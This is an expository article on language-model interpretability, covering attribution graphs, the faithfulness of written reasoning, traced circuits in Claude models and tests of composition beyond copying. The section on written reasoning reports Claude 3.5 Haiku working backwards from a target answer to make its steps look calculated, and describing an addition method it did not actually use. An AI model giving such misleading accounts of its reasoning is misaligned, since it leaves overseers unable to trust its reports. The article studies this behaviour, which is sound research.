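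*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how researchers correct the mismatch for a particular prompt. If a feed-forward step produces 10 at some position and the transcoder predicts 8, they add an error term of 2. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the original output for that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would produce it with any transcoder. The same error terms would be wrong on a different prompt.

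### The attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where aₛ is the activity of the first feature and w is the weight of the connection between them. With attention frozen, the arrows into a feature simply add up. Suppose one feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to a second feature, giving an arrow of 1.5. If another arrow contributes −0.4 and an error term contributes 0.3, the total is 1.4. The second feature becomes active if its threshold is lower than that, and the graph shows which inputs were responsible.

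A complete graph can have millions of arrows, even for a short prompt, so the program removes those with little influence on the output. What remains often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. In one example of a model completing an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, meaning that most of the important input came from features and tokens rather than error terms. Cutting the graph to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 0.58. Researchers then group similar features by hand and label the groups. Each graph explains one token, so a 500-token answer would need 500 graphs.

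Several parts of the computation are missing from these graphs.

- **Attention.** Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it did not show how the model had picked out 1945. That choice depended on the attention patterns, which the method had frozen. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, presented a way to explain attention patterns through features and add the result to the graph.
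- **Unexplained error.** When a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had set off the refusal.
- **Inactive features.** A feature can matter because others suppressed it, but the graph normally contains only active ones.
- **Features at the wrong level.** The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for one feature that was active in all twelve. There was none. Larger transcoders, which make smaller errors, produced even narrower features.

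Labels are a further source of error, because people infer them from examples. Labels for features involved in two-digit addition are unusually easy to check, since researchers can run all 10,000 combinations and record when each feature is active. When they did this, they found that they had mislabelled several features by relying on text examples alone. For instance, they had thought that one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. Researchers cannot run every case for features that concern refusals or tone.

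### How much the graphs explain

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied these tools to Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimated that the tools gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts tried. This estimate is the researchers' own judgement, and they chose the prompts. They also say that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their published examples, such as the model working out that Dallas is in Texas before naming Austin as the state capital, are therefore evidence that certain mechanisms exist, but not that they are typical.

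Later papers report higher figures, but on narrower measures. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports cross-layer transcoders for two small models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, that explain 70–80% of the variation in the outputs they imitate. Their graphs have a completeness score of about 0.95, and about 80% of the prompt's influence on the output passes through features alone. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion weights matched the original on 98.7% of tokens. That test used a narrow set of prompts about one kind of task, whereas the 50% for the 18-layer model came from varied text with the easy tokens excluded. Neither result changes the estimate of a quarter, because a graph can be nearly complete and still too complicated for anyone to understand.

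A replacement model can also give the right output by a different route. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues changed the activity of features in the original model and compared the effects with those in the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but over more layers the differences grew considerably, especially in the size of the effects. In a separate test, the strength of one feature's influence on another, according to the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. The graphs are therefore reasonable for forming hypotheses about which features matter, but much less reliable for predicting what a particular change would do many steps later.

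The LessWrong post *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a network that researchers built and whose computation they knew exactly. Its four inputs, a, b, c and d, are each true or false. The first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second layer combines the two results. A cross-layer transcoder learned to reproduce both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. Its eight working features formed a lookup table that went directly from the inputs to the final answer. In the real network, removing the second step breaks the computation.

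The likely cause is the penalty for active features. Once a first-layer feature is active, letting it contribute to later layers adds almost nothing to the penalty, so skipping a step is penalized less than representing it. There are similar signs in real models. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders for each layer had no such imbalance. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true computation in GPT-2. One commenter argued that the wrong route matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. But anyone who wants to know whether a model calculates an answer or looks it up needs the graph to show the missing step.

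### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and reading these steps seems far easier than tracing features. The steps can affect the answer because they become part of the context. But they contain only the sampled tokens, not the internal activity that made those tokens probable.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes experiments on whether a model's written reasoning matches its computation. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. A model the group trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid steps and still reached the right answer. Researchers at New York University found a year earlier that strings of dots could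 work in place of written steps. The extra tokens apparently let the network do more computation, even if they mean nothing.

Attribution graphs have also exposed misleading written reasoning. In one case that Lindsey and colleagues traced, Claude 3.5 Haiku had a target answer before it wrote out its steps. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from that answer to a value that would make the steps lead to it. A reader would have thought the value was the result of a calculation.

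The evidence that written reasoning is informative is weaker. Models are more accurate on reasoning tasks when they write out steps. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts this but doubts that the text is a faithful record of the computation. A 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found that 30–60% of the steps written by open reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics problems, which implies that the other 40–70% had more than a minimal effect. Readers who could identify those steps would learn something about how the model reached its answer, but the text does not mark them.

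Written steps are also useful when someone can check them. A mathematician can verify a proof line by line, even if the network arrived at it in some other way. This check shows whether the answer is right, but not how the network produced it.

It is unclear how far the negative results apply to the strongest models. The researchers whom Quanta Magazine interviewed agreed that findings from smaller open models may not hold for them. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that one critical study, by researchers at Apple, had measured a training quirk that newer models lack. However, that study tested whether models can reason reliably, not whether their written steps are accurate. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful steps. Outsiders cannot easily resolve the question, because OpenAI, Google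 DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw reasoning. In 2026, OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the reasoning behind a geometry proof.

### Whether the opacity will last

Lindsey and colleagues think researchers can close the gaps in understanding by working on the known limitations of their methods. They expect quite different methods to replace cross-layer transcoders, and they regard their current results as a lower limit on what such tools can do. The work on attention patterns supports this view, since it addressed one of the largest gaps within months. Larger dictionaries have also reduced the reconstruction error. But they made features narrower and, in tests by Ameisen and colleagues, made the predicted effects of changes slightly less accurate, so size alone will probably not be enough.

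Barez and colleagues are less optimistic, and warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. Their survey distinguishes "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at complete mechanistic understanding, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims at particular safety tasks and can succeed without a complete explanation.

The argument that language models will stay opaque starts from Lindsey and colleagues' own finding that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". Mitchell similarly says that AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein shapes, is useful even though it works by extremely complex statistical associations that nobody knows. Neither claims that a short explanation is impossible.

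There is a strong argument that no complete description of a whole model can be short. By the earlier estimate, a model with 8 billion weights can hold 29 billion bits, enough to fill about 60,000 novels at one bit per character. If the model uses most of this capacity for separate facts and passages, a complete description has to cover them all, however good the tools are. The argument doesn't apply to a single answer, which may depend on only a small part of what the model has stored. The success on a quarter of the Haiku prompts suggests that short explanations of single answers sometimes exist.

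The network may also have no unique set of features to find. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points can learn different dictionaries. If several sets of features reconstruct the same activity equally well, reconstruction accuracy cannot show which of them the network uses. Some concepts also do not correspond to a single direction. In one set of experiments, the days of the week lay on a circle in a two-dimensional plane, and changing the activity in that plane changed the model's answers. Sharkey and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, question whether the assumptions behind sparse dictionaries are valid or merely useful.

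## What traced computations show about how new outputs are put together

Researchers can test an explanation of a single answer by changing the activity that the explanation names, even if they are unsure that they have found the right set of features. Lindsey and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their most instructive cases are a two-step question, a rhyming couplet and a sum.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

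Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". It could do this with a stored link from Dallas to Austin, or by first finding the state and then the state's capital. The attribution graph contains both routes. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that makes the names of capitals more probable. The Texas features and this group then jointly activate features that favour "Austin".

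The graph describes a replacement model, so the researchers ran their tests on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the group of features for capitals hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group for capitals, Haiku wrote something that was not a capital. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. In the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

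The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a stored link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain that answer. The network evidently has a step that supplies the capital of whichever state's features are active. This step seems to work best for US states, because the researchers sometimes had to activate the features of other places more strongly before the answer changed.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

When asked for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that the important activity occurred at the line break, before the model began the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at that point. The "rabbit" features later made "rabbit" more probable at the end of the line and contributed to the choice of "like" in the middle. The researchers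 had expected the model to improvise the line and pick a rhyme when it reached the last word.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". They also tried replacing the planned word with "green" at each position, but this affected the last word only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 other poems, they inserted either "green" or "rabbit" as the planned word, and the line ended with that word in 70% of cases. One poem opened with a moon that "casts its gentle light", which Haiku had originally rhymed with "night". With "green" inserted, the second line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes.

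Pre-training rewards only next-token prediction, but a writer's choice of rhyme affects the words leading up to it. A network that works out a likely rhyme early can therefore predict those words better. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so it is unclear whether Haiku usually plans its rhymes. The transcoder may have missed the features in the other half of the poems, or Haiku may not have planned those lines.

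### Adding 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has several parallel paths. One estimates the sum's rough size by combining "near 36" with "near 60", which activates a feature for sums near 92. In another, which handles only final digits, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The sum near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is Haiku's answer.

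Ameisen and colleagues suppressed parts of these paths.

| Features suppressed | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|
| none | 95 |
| "ends in 6" | 98 |
| "ends in 9" | 91 |
| "6 plus 9" | spread over a range of about five numbers |

Suppressing either final digit changed the last digit of the answer but left the leading 9 intact, as expected if separate paths handle the two digits. The exact answers are harder to explain. The 98 looks as if the network had added 9 to 9, but then suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. The experiment supports the division into paths but does not show that anyone can predict what the network does when one of them is suppressed.

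The "6 plus 9" feature is necessary because of how features work. A feature becomes active when a total, g, is above zero, and each of the two numbers adds its own fixed contribution to that total. It follows that

$$g(1,4)+g(2,3)=g(1,3)+g(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" would need both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4. A network therefore cannot get from two numbers to a general feature for their sum in one step. It needs intermediate features for particular pairs, much like the addition table that children memorize.

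When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Nothing in the graph corresponds to this method. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations in its training text and learned to calculate them by a separate process.

### Parts that work in new combinations

In all three cases, the network combines parts that it can also use elsewhere. The "6 plus 9" feature applies to 200 of the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100, and it is also active in text that contains no sums. In one citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped Haiku predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced it with the "9 plus 9" feature, the prediction became 1998.

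Lindsey and colleagues also showed that three parts of one answer could be changed separately. Haiku had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in each language. When they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. They could also change only the language. The synonym experiment worked only at about four times the features' normal activity, so it shows what the later steps can do with unusual input rather than what happens in ordinary use.

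A network can answer more questions than it has stored answers because it can reuse parts. Suppose it has stored which state each of 1,000 cities is in, and five facts about each of 50 states. It can combine these 1,250 links to answer 5,000 questions, five about each city's state, including questions nobody has written down. Similarly, the rule that ignored the animal in the three-sentence corpus reused "slept" to allow for "the dog slept".

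Of the three cases, probably only the line about the rabbit was new to the corpus. Web text very likely contains the sum of 36 and 59 and mentions Austin near Dallas, so the evidence that the steps work on new inputs comes from the replacements. Ameisen and colleagues give a more natural example of a new input, using a smaller research model. They gave the model the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by an opening bracket and an N, and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph had a separate path from each of the last three words to that word's initial.

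### Recalling a stored link

In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, Beckmann (2026) argues that neural networks retrieve features as well as combining simple ones into complex ones, and that the usual picture leaves out retrieval. A feature for Michael Jordan can activate features for basketball and the Chicago Bulls because the weights store those links, which are not in the prompt. Combination alone therefore cannot explain how a short prompt yields a biography of Jordan.

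Beckmann concedes a difficulty with the distinction. A layer multiplies its input features by a table of weights, and one can read the same multiplication in two ways. Each output is a combination of many inputs, and each input also retrieves a stored row of outputs. To tell the two apart in practice, he proposes measuring how far a single input dominates an output feature k:

$$CR_k=\frac{\max_i |w_{ik}|}{\sum_i |w_{ik}|}$$

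Here w_ik is the weight from input feature i to output feature k. With weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the ratio is 0.9, which suggests recall. With ten equal weights, it is 0.1, which suggests combination. Beckmann has not applied the measure to a trained model, and most features may lie in between.

The traced cases suggest that a single token often depends on both stored facts and a computation that combines them. When Ameisen and colleagues had a model complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it gave "basketball" a probability of 65%. One path ran from "plays" and "sport" and favoured sports in general. Another ran from the name and favoured basketball over football. Suppressing the start of either path greatly reduced the probability of "basketball" but had less effect on the other path. In the Dallas case, too, the model has stored the links from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to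 Austin, and only has to connect them when it produces the answer.

In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) looked for separate parts of the network for recall and reasoning. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, 30 questions of each kind and identified the layers, attention heads and neurons that responded more to one kind than the other. Disabling the parts for recall lowered accuracy by 15% on recall questions and 2% on reasoning questions. Disabling the parts for reasoning lowered accuracy by 3% on recall questions and 14% on reasoning questions.

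This is weak evidence. With 30 questions of each kind, a 15% drop is at most four or five questions. Fartale and colleagues conclude that early layers support recall and later ones reasoning, but two of the three layers they consistently classed as reasoning layers are near the start of the network. Some of their reasoning questions also contain the answer, such as one that states that France is in Europe before asking which continent Paris is in.

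### Unspoken words in the middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested intermediate steps on more prompts and in newer Claude models. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the activity h in one layer. They calculate how a small change in h would change the activity of the last layer, at the same token and at later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives a table J for each layer, which they use to turn the activity into a score for every token:

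$$\text{lens}(h)=\text{softmax}\bigl(W\,\text{norm}(J h)\bigr)$$

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores, and norm rescales the vector. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activity would generally make the model more likely to write, now or later. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to any one prompt.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens gave "spider" a high score in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activity for "spider" with the activity for "ant", Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, each time using a random substitute from the same category. The answer changed to match the substitute in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5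 and Opus 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether exchanging "spider" merely replaced one answer with another, which could happen if the activity for "spider" already contained some of the activity for "8". They found that exchanging the intermediate worked in earlier layers than exchanging the answers directly, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, so the model was using "spider" before it had the answer. In a calculation with three steps, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens scores in that order through the layers.

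The directions that the lens finds account for at most about 10% of the variation in a layer's activity. Gurnee and colleagues call this part the J-space. To find out how much depends on it, they removed its ten strongest directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. Accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero when they did this over a wide band of layers. Performance on multiple-choice tests, judging sentiment and finding an answer in a given passage was almost unaffected. Performance on school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from its own text.

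Open trivia questions, which mainly test recall, also suffered badly, so these results do not divide tasks neatly into recall and combination. The researchers suggest that the J-space matters when the model has to pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the prompt requires. In one test, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Sonnet 4.5 processed a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The fluency of new text therefore seems to depend largely on activity that this lens does not capture.

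Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, it does not show how concepts relate, and some of its top words make no sense to a human reader. The tests used questions with a known intermediate step that can be expressed in one word, so the 70% figure is not an estimate for ordinary text. The method needs only the model's weights and some sample text, so outsiders can try it on open models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example.

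The "global workspace" in the title is a theory of how the brain makes some information available for speech and reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues say that language models have only some of the features the theory describes, and they take no position on whether the models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison with the brain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Their questions to one of the researchers led to further findings while the work was in progress.

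### From copying to composing

These experiments examine finished models. A simpler way to use a prompt is to copy from it. An attention layer contains several heads, each with its own attention pattern, and researchers have traced much of this copying to pairs of heads. Olsson and colleagues described a kind called induction heads in 2022. Suppose a text begins "Zelda Quimby opened the door" and later mentions "Zelda" again, and each name is one token.

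1. In an early layer, a head adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector. The vector for "Quimby" now also records that "Zelda" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Zelda" draws most strongly on earlier tokens whose vectors record "Zelda" as the preceding token. Here that is "Quimby".
3. The head copies the identity of "Quimby" into the vector at the second "Zelda", which makes "Quimby" more probable as the next token.

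The procedure works even if no training document contains the name, because it depends only on repetition within the prompt. A model can therefore produce a sequence that is not in its training data by copying from the prompt.

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which copying from an example can give the wrong answer. A typical prompt defines four endings for made-up words: "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then gives three examples, including "big one zud", which becomes "zud-or-um", and the model has to convert "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um". The words and endings change with every prompt, so a model cannot have memorized the answers.

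The researchers compared the probabilities of these two answers in 17 models. Six models gave the copied answer at least 70% of the combined probability, eight gave it at most 30%, and three were in between. Model size did not explain the difference, since Pythia with 12 billion weights copied and Qwen3 with 1.7 billion composed. To test what controlled the answer, the researchers blocked the model from using either the copied ending or the word "many" when it answered. Blocking the ending had more effect in the models that copied, and blocking "many" had more effect in those that composed.

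They then followed OLMo 2 7B through its pre-training.

| Change in OLMo 2 7B | Tokens of training |
|---|---|
| The word "many" affects the answer more than the copied ending does | between 336 and 630 billion |
| The model picks the right answer from four more often than chance | about 1.5 trillion |
| The model writes the right answer without a list to choose from | about 3.6 trillion |

A test of accuracy would have missed the earliest change. The changes do not always happen in that order. Of 16 other training runs, only four clearly learned the task, and two of those met every criterion for the same order. When the researchers trained a model directly on the task, the changes happened at the same time or accuracy improved first.

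Further training experiments showed that suppressing copying is not enough to make a model compose. In SmolLM2 with 360 million weights, Yang and colleagues penalized the ten attention heads that most promoted the copied answer until those heads placed almost no attention on the copied ending. The model still never wrote the correct form. For the version with 1.7 billion weights, they continued training on text in which 3% was synthetic documents that define endings and then prompt for them. Within 50 million tokens, the copied answer's share fell from 0.82 to nearly zero, and the model wrote the correct form 56% of the time. Training on a billion tokens that included ordinary passages defining and then using a term had no such effect.

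The models learned narrow skills. With low-rank adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights, five models with 7 or 8 billion weights learned to do the endings task almost perfectly, but their results on other tests of composition did not reliably improve. Training a model on different exercises, in which it had to apply a definition given in the text, raised its accuracy at sorting text under made-up labels by 17.6, 17.2 and 3.7 points on three collections, but did not improve its results on the endings task. Yang and colleagues conclude that learning from a prompt consists of several abilities that develop separately. They tested only one main task, so other forms of composition may develop in a different order.

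### How far a few cases reach

One well-tested case is enough to refute a claim about all outputs. If Haiku chose even one rhyme before writing the line, then the claim that language models never prepare a word in advance is false. The California replacement likewise refutes the idea that every answer comes from a direct link between the words of the prompt and those of the answer.

The same cases are weak evidence about most outputs, because Lindsey and colleagues picked them from their successes. Gurnee and colleagues provide better evidence because they reported a failure rate for their 50 questions, but they chose questions with an intermediate step. To support a general claim, researchers would need to draw prompts at random from ordinary use, record a prediction before each intervention, and count the failures.

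Gurnee and colleagues came closest to studying ordinary prose when they removed the strongest J-space directions while Sonnet 4.5 processed a large sample of ordinary documents. At most positions, this changed the model's next-token prediction far less than it changed the answers to the two-step questions. In the published examples where the prediction did change, the text was still fluent but no longer reflected something the model had inferred, such as a botanist's nationality. Inferred intermediates of this kind therefore seem to matter at a minority of tokens in ordinary prose. None of the main cases covers how a model arranges the argument of an essay or the plot of a story, and the longest output among them is a single line of verse.

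## Tasks and proofs that copying cannot supply

Most of the traced answers, such as Austin or 95, are probably somewhere in the training text. Researchers can also test whether models only reuse what they have read by setting tasks whose answers cannot be in that text and checking the output. This doesn't require looking inside the network, but it requires a good argument that the answer was absent and a reliable way to recognise a correct one.

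### Two versions of the parrot claim

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced the phrase in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper largely about the problems with ever larger models, such as energy use and biases in web text. They described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". They argued that the output seems meaningful because readers supply the meaning.

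Stitching can produce text that is not in the corpus, so a new sentence is not evidence against this claim. The part of the claim about meaning is hard to test from outputs. If meaning requires a speaker who intends to communicate something, correct answers cannot prove that a model has it.

Many people use the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a stronger claim that is easier to test. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) defines this claim as the view that surface patterns, such as which tokens tend to occur together, ultimately explain everything a model does. If that were true, a model could not follow an instruction whose correct result looks unlike any text it has seen. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) uses a less demanding standard, by which a model has gone beyond parroting if it can correctly combine skills and a topic that never appear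 together in its training data.

### Counting combinations of skills

Skill-Mix is a writing test. A program draws k skills at random from a list of 101, such as metaphor, red herring or modus ponens (the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q"). It also draws one of 100 topics, such as sewing or beekeeping. The model must illustrate all the skills while writing about the topic in at most k − 1 sentences, so it cannot give each skill its own sentence. In one task with four skills, GPT-4 wrote as a duelist who says his victory is as certain as an object's fall to the ground and that only an uneven battlefield could defeat him. When the researchers tried such tasks themselves, they took more than seven minutes on average.

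There are about 79 million ways to choose five skills from 101, so pairing each combination with one of 100 topics gives 7.9 billion tasks. The researchers estimate that RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens, has up to 50 billion sentences, enough to include an answer to every task. The argument that copying cannot supply the answers therefore also requires the skills and topics to be rare.

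To find out how rare they are, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 look for them in thousands of random three-sentence passages from RedPajama. Once they had dropped 17 common skills, the average skill appeared in at most 1.44% of passages and the average topic in at most 0.22%. If skills and topics occur independently of each other, the average number of passages in the corpus for each combination of k skills and a topic is at most

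$$p_s^{\,k}\;p_t\;L$$

where p_s and p_t are the two frequencies and L is the number of sentences. For five skills, this is 0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion, or about 0.07, so no more than 7% of the five-skill combinations can be in the corpus. The table sets this figure beside the share of tasks on which the models earned full marks. Strict scoring leaves out the common skills and gives no credit for a skill that the text mentions by name.

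| Skills to combine | Passages in the corpus per combination, at most | GPT-4 | GPT-4, strict scoring | GPT-3.5, strict scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23,000 | 94% | 95% | 40% |
| 3 | 330 | 68% | 66% | 4% |
| 4 | 4.7 | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 36% | 12% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 29% | 8% | not tested |

With up to four skills, the calculation cannot rule out that a model had seen every combination. With five, even if GPT-4 succeeded on every combination in the corpus, that would account for at most 7 of the 12 percentage points, so at least 5 would have to come from combinations it had never seen. With six skills, nearly all its successes would be on new combinations. Yu and colleagues found no similar evidence for any other model.

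The five-skill result is fragile. The researchers drew 100 combinations for each number of skills, and on average only about 39 of 100 five-skill combinations contain no common skill. The 12% therefore probably represents about five answers, too few to distinguish from the 7% limit. GPT-4's training corpus is also not public. If it had ten times as many sentences as RedPajama, the limit would rise to 70% and the argument would fail. The six-skill result would still hold with a corpus that large, because its limit would be only 1%, but it probably depends on two or three answers.

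The assumption of independence matters even more for six skills, but Yu and colleagues checked it only for pairs. Six skills form 15 pairs. If each pair occurred together a third more often than chance, and these effects multiplied, the full combination would be about 75 times as common as estimated, which would close almost the whole gap between 0.1% and 8%.

There are also reasons to doubt the scores. Each score is the best of three attempts, and GPT-4 graded all the texts, including its own. In a small test, GPT-4's marks differed from the average of five human graders by about as much as a typical human grader's did. The human graders were less likely than GPT-4 to accept that the texts made sense.

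Even if every assumption holds, the calculation only rules out GPT-4 having seen the whole combination. GPT-4 could still have combined familiar ways of writing a metaphor and a red herring, which is close to the stitching that Bender and colleagues describe. Skill-Mix is therefore better evidence against copying than against the parrot claim.

The scores are dated, since both GPT models have long had successors. The test grew out of a theory by Arora and Goyal, which predicts that a model ten times larger can combine about twice as many skills. A follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), trained a small model, Llama 2 13B, on texts that combined one to three skills. Before this extra training, the model had almost never earned full marks with four skills. Afterwards it was better at combining four and five, including skills that did not appear in the extra training.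 It had apparently learned something about combining skills that was not tied to particular ones.

### Languages with invented rules

Zimmerman and colleagues tested the stronger claim more directly in a preprint from October 2026. They described invented languages in plain English and asked models to write in them or translate into them. They designed the rules so that correct output would look unlike ordinary text. They collected 50 outputs per rule from each of five models, but two of the five are the same network, Qwen3 32B, run with and without written reasoning. The others are GPT-4o, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3 70B, which is a base model (one that has had no post-training).

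Under one rule, the model must write a 20-sentence story with words made from letter pairs that are very rare in English, such as QJ and VX. The prompt lists dozens of these pairs. A control prompt includes the same list, but the story must be in English. The table gives the median share of letter pairs in the output that were on the list.

| Model | Ordinary English story | English story after the list | Story in the invented language |
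|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| Qwen3 without written reasoning | 0% | 4.2% | 40% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 33% |
| Qwen3 with written reasoning | 0.03% | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3, base model | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

These shares include any English that a model wrote around its story. Without that English, the share for the invented language rose to 63% for Qwen3 with written reasoning and to 71% for OLMo 2. The base model's stories in the invented language were not reliably different from the English stories it wrote after the list.

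The presence of the letter pairs in the prompt isn't enough to make the model output them. But a model could do well on this rule by copying pairs from the list when the prompt asks for the new language and ignoring the list when it asks for English. This is a fairly weak test of abstraction, because models can copy from a prompt using simple mechanisms.

Another pair of rules leaves less to copy. Both require the model to write English with an extra, irrelevant verb in every clause, marked with the ending "-qw". The second also requires the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning to the clause's other verb. In all five models, including the base model, the paired verbs were less similar under the second rule. Neighbouring verbs in ordinary English tend to be related, so the instruction made the models move away from a common pattern.

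The hardest rule uses about 17 instructions to define a language written in digits. The prompt spells out the digits as words, so a model can't copy any of the answer from it. The correct translation of "Her mother's cat was happy" begins 354075608095, with a zero between words.

| English word | Translation | How it is built |
|---|---|---|
| her | 354 | pronoun (3), female (5), possessive pronoun (4) |
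| mother's | 756 | father (7), female (5), possessive noun (6) |
| cat | 8 | cat (8) |
| was | 95 | to be (9), past tense (5) |

Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight training corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, a phrase about zero as a space symbol, and it occurred in unrelated texts. They also found that counts from these corpora could not predict the correct answers token by token.

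On a scale from 0 to 1, the median similarity to the correct translation was 0.65 for Qwen3 with written reasoning and 0.06 for GPT-4o, the next best. It was zero for OLMo 2 and the base model. Qwen3 with written reasoning sometimes got the whole answer exactly right, which is the strongest evidence in the study because a program that joined digits according to how they usually follow each other could not do this. The strong claim covers everything a model does, so a few clear exceptions are enough to refute it.

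The study provides much less evidence about pre-training. Without written reasoning, the same Qwen3 network scored no higher than GPT-4o on the digit language, so most of its success depended on written reasoning, which it had learned in post-training. The base model did poorly throughout, though perhaps partly because base models do not reliably follow instructions. The made-up word endings that OLMo 2 7B learned to combine during pre-training are better evidence.

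Zimmerman and colleagues present their results as proof that some abstraction exists in some models. They do not claim that the models understand language as people do, or that they reason. They think a model can form abstractions by learning to predict text, so they don't treat statistics and abstraction as alternatives. Two of the three versions of their control prompt were identical by mistake. A second paper is meant to cover the corrected data and most of the 14 rules they designed.

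### New results in mathematics

Proving a statement that nobody has proved before is a more demanding test than an invented language, because no one can write the answer key in advance. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own research, chosen to be unlikely to appear in any training data. They had solved the questions but not published the solutions, and they kept the answers encrypted while others tried the questions. OpenAI first thought that six of its model's ten attempts were probably correct, then conceded that one of the six was wrong.

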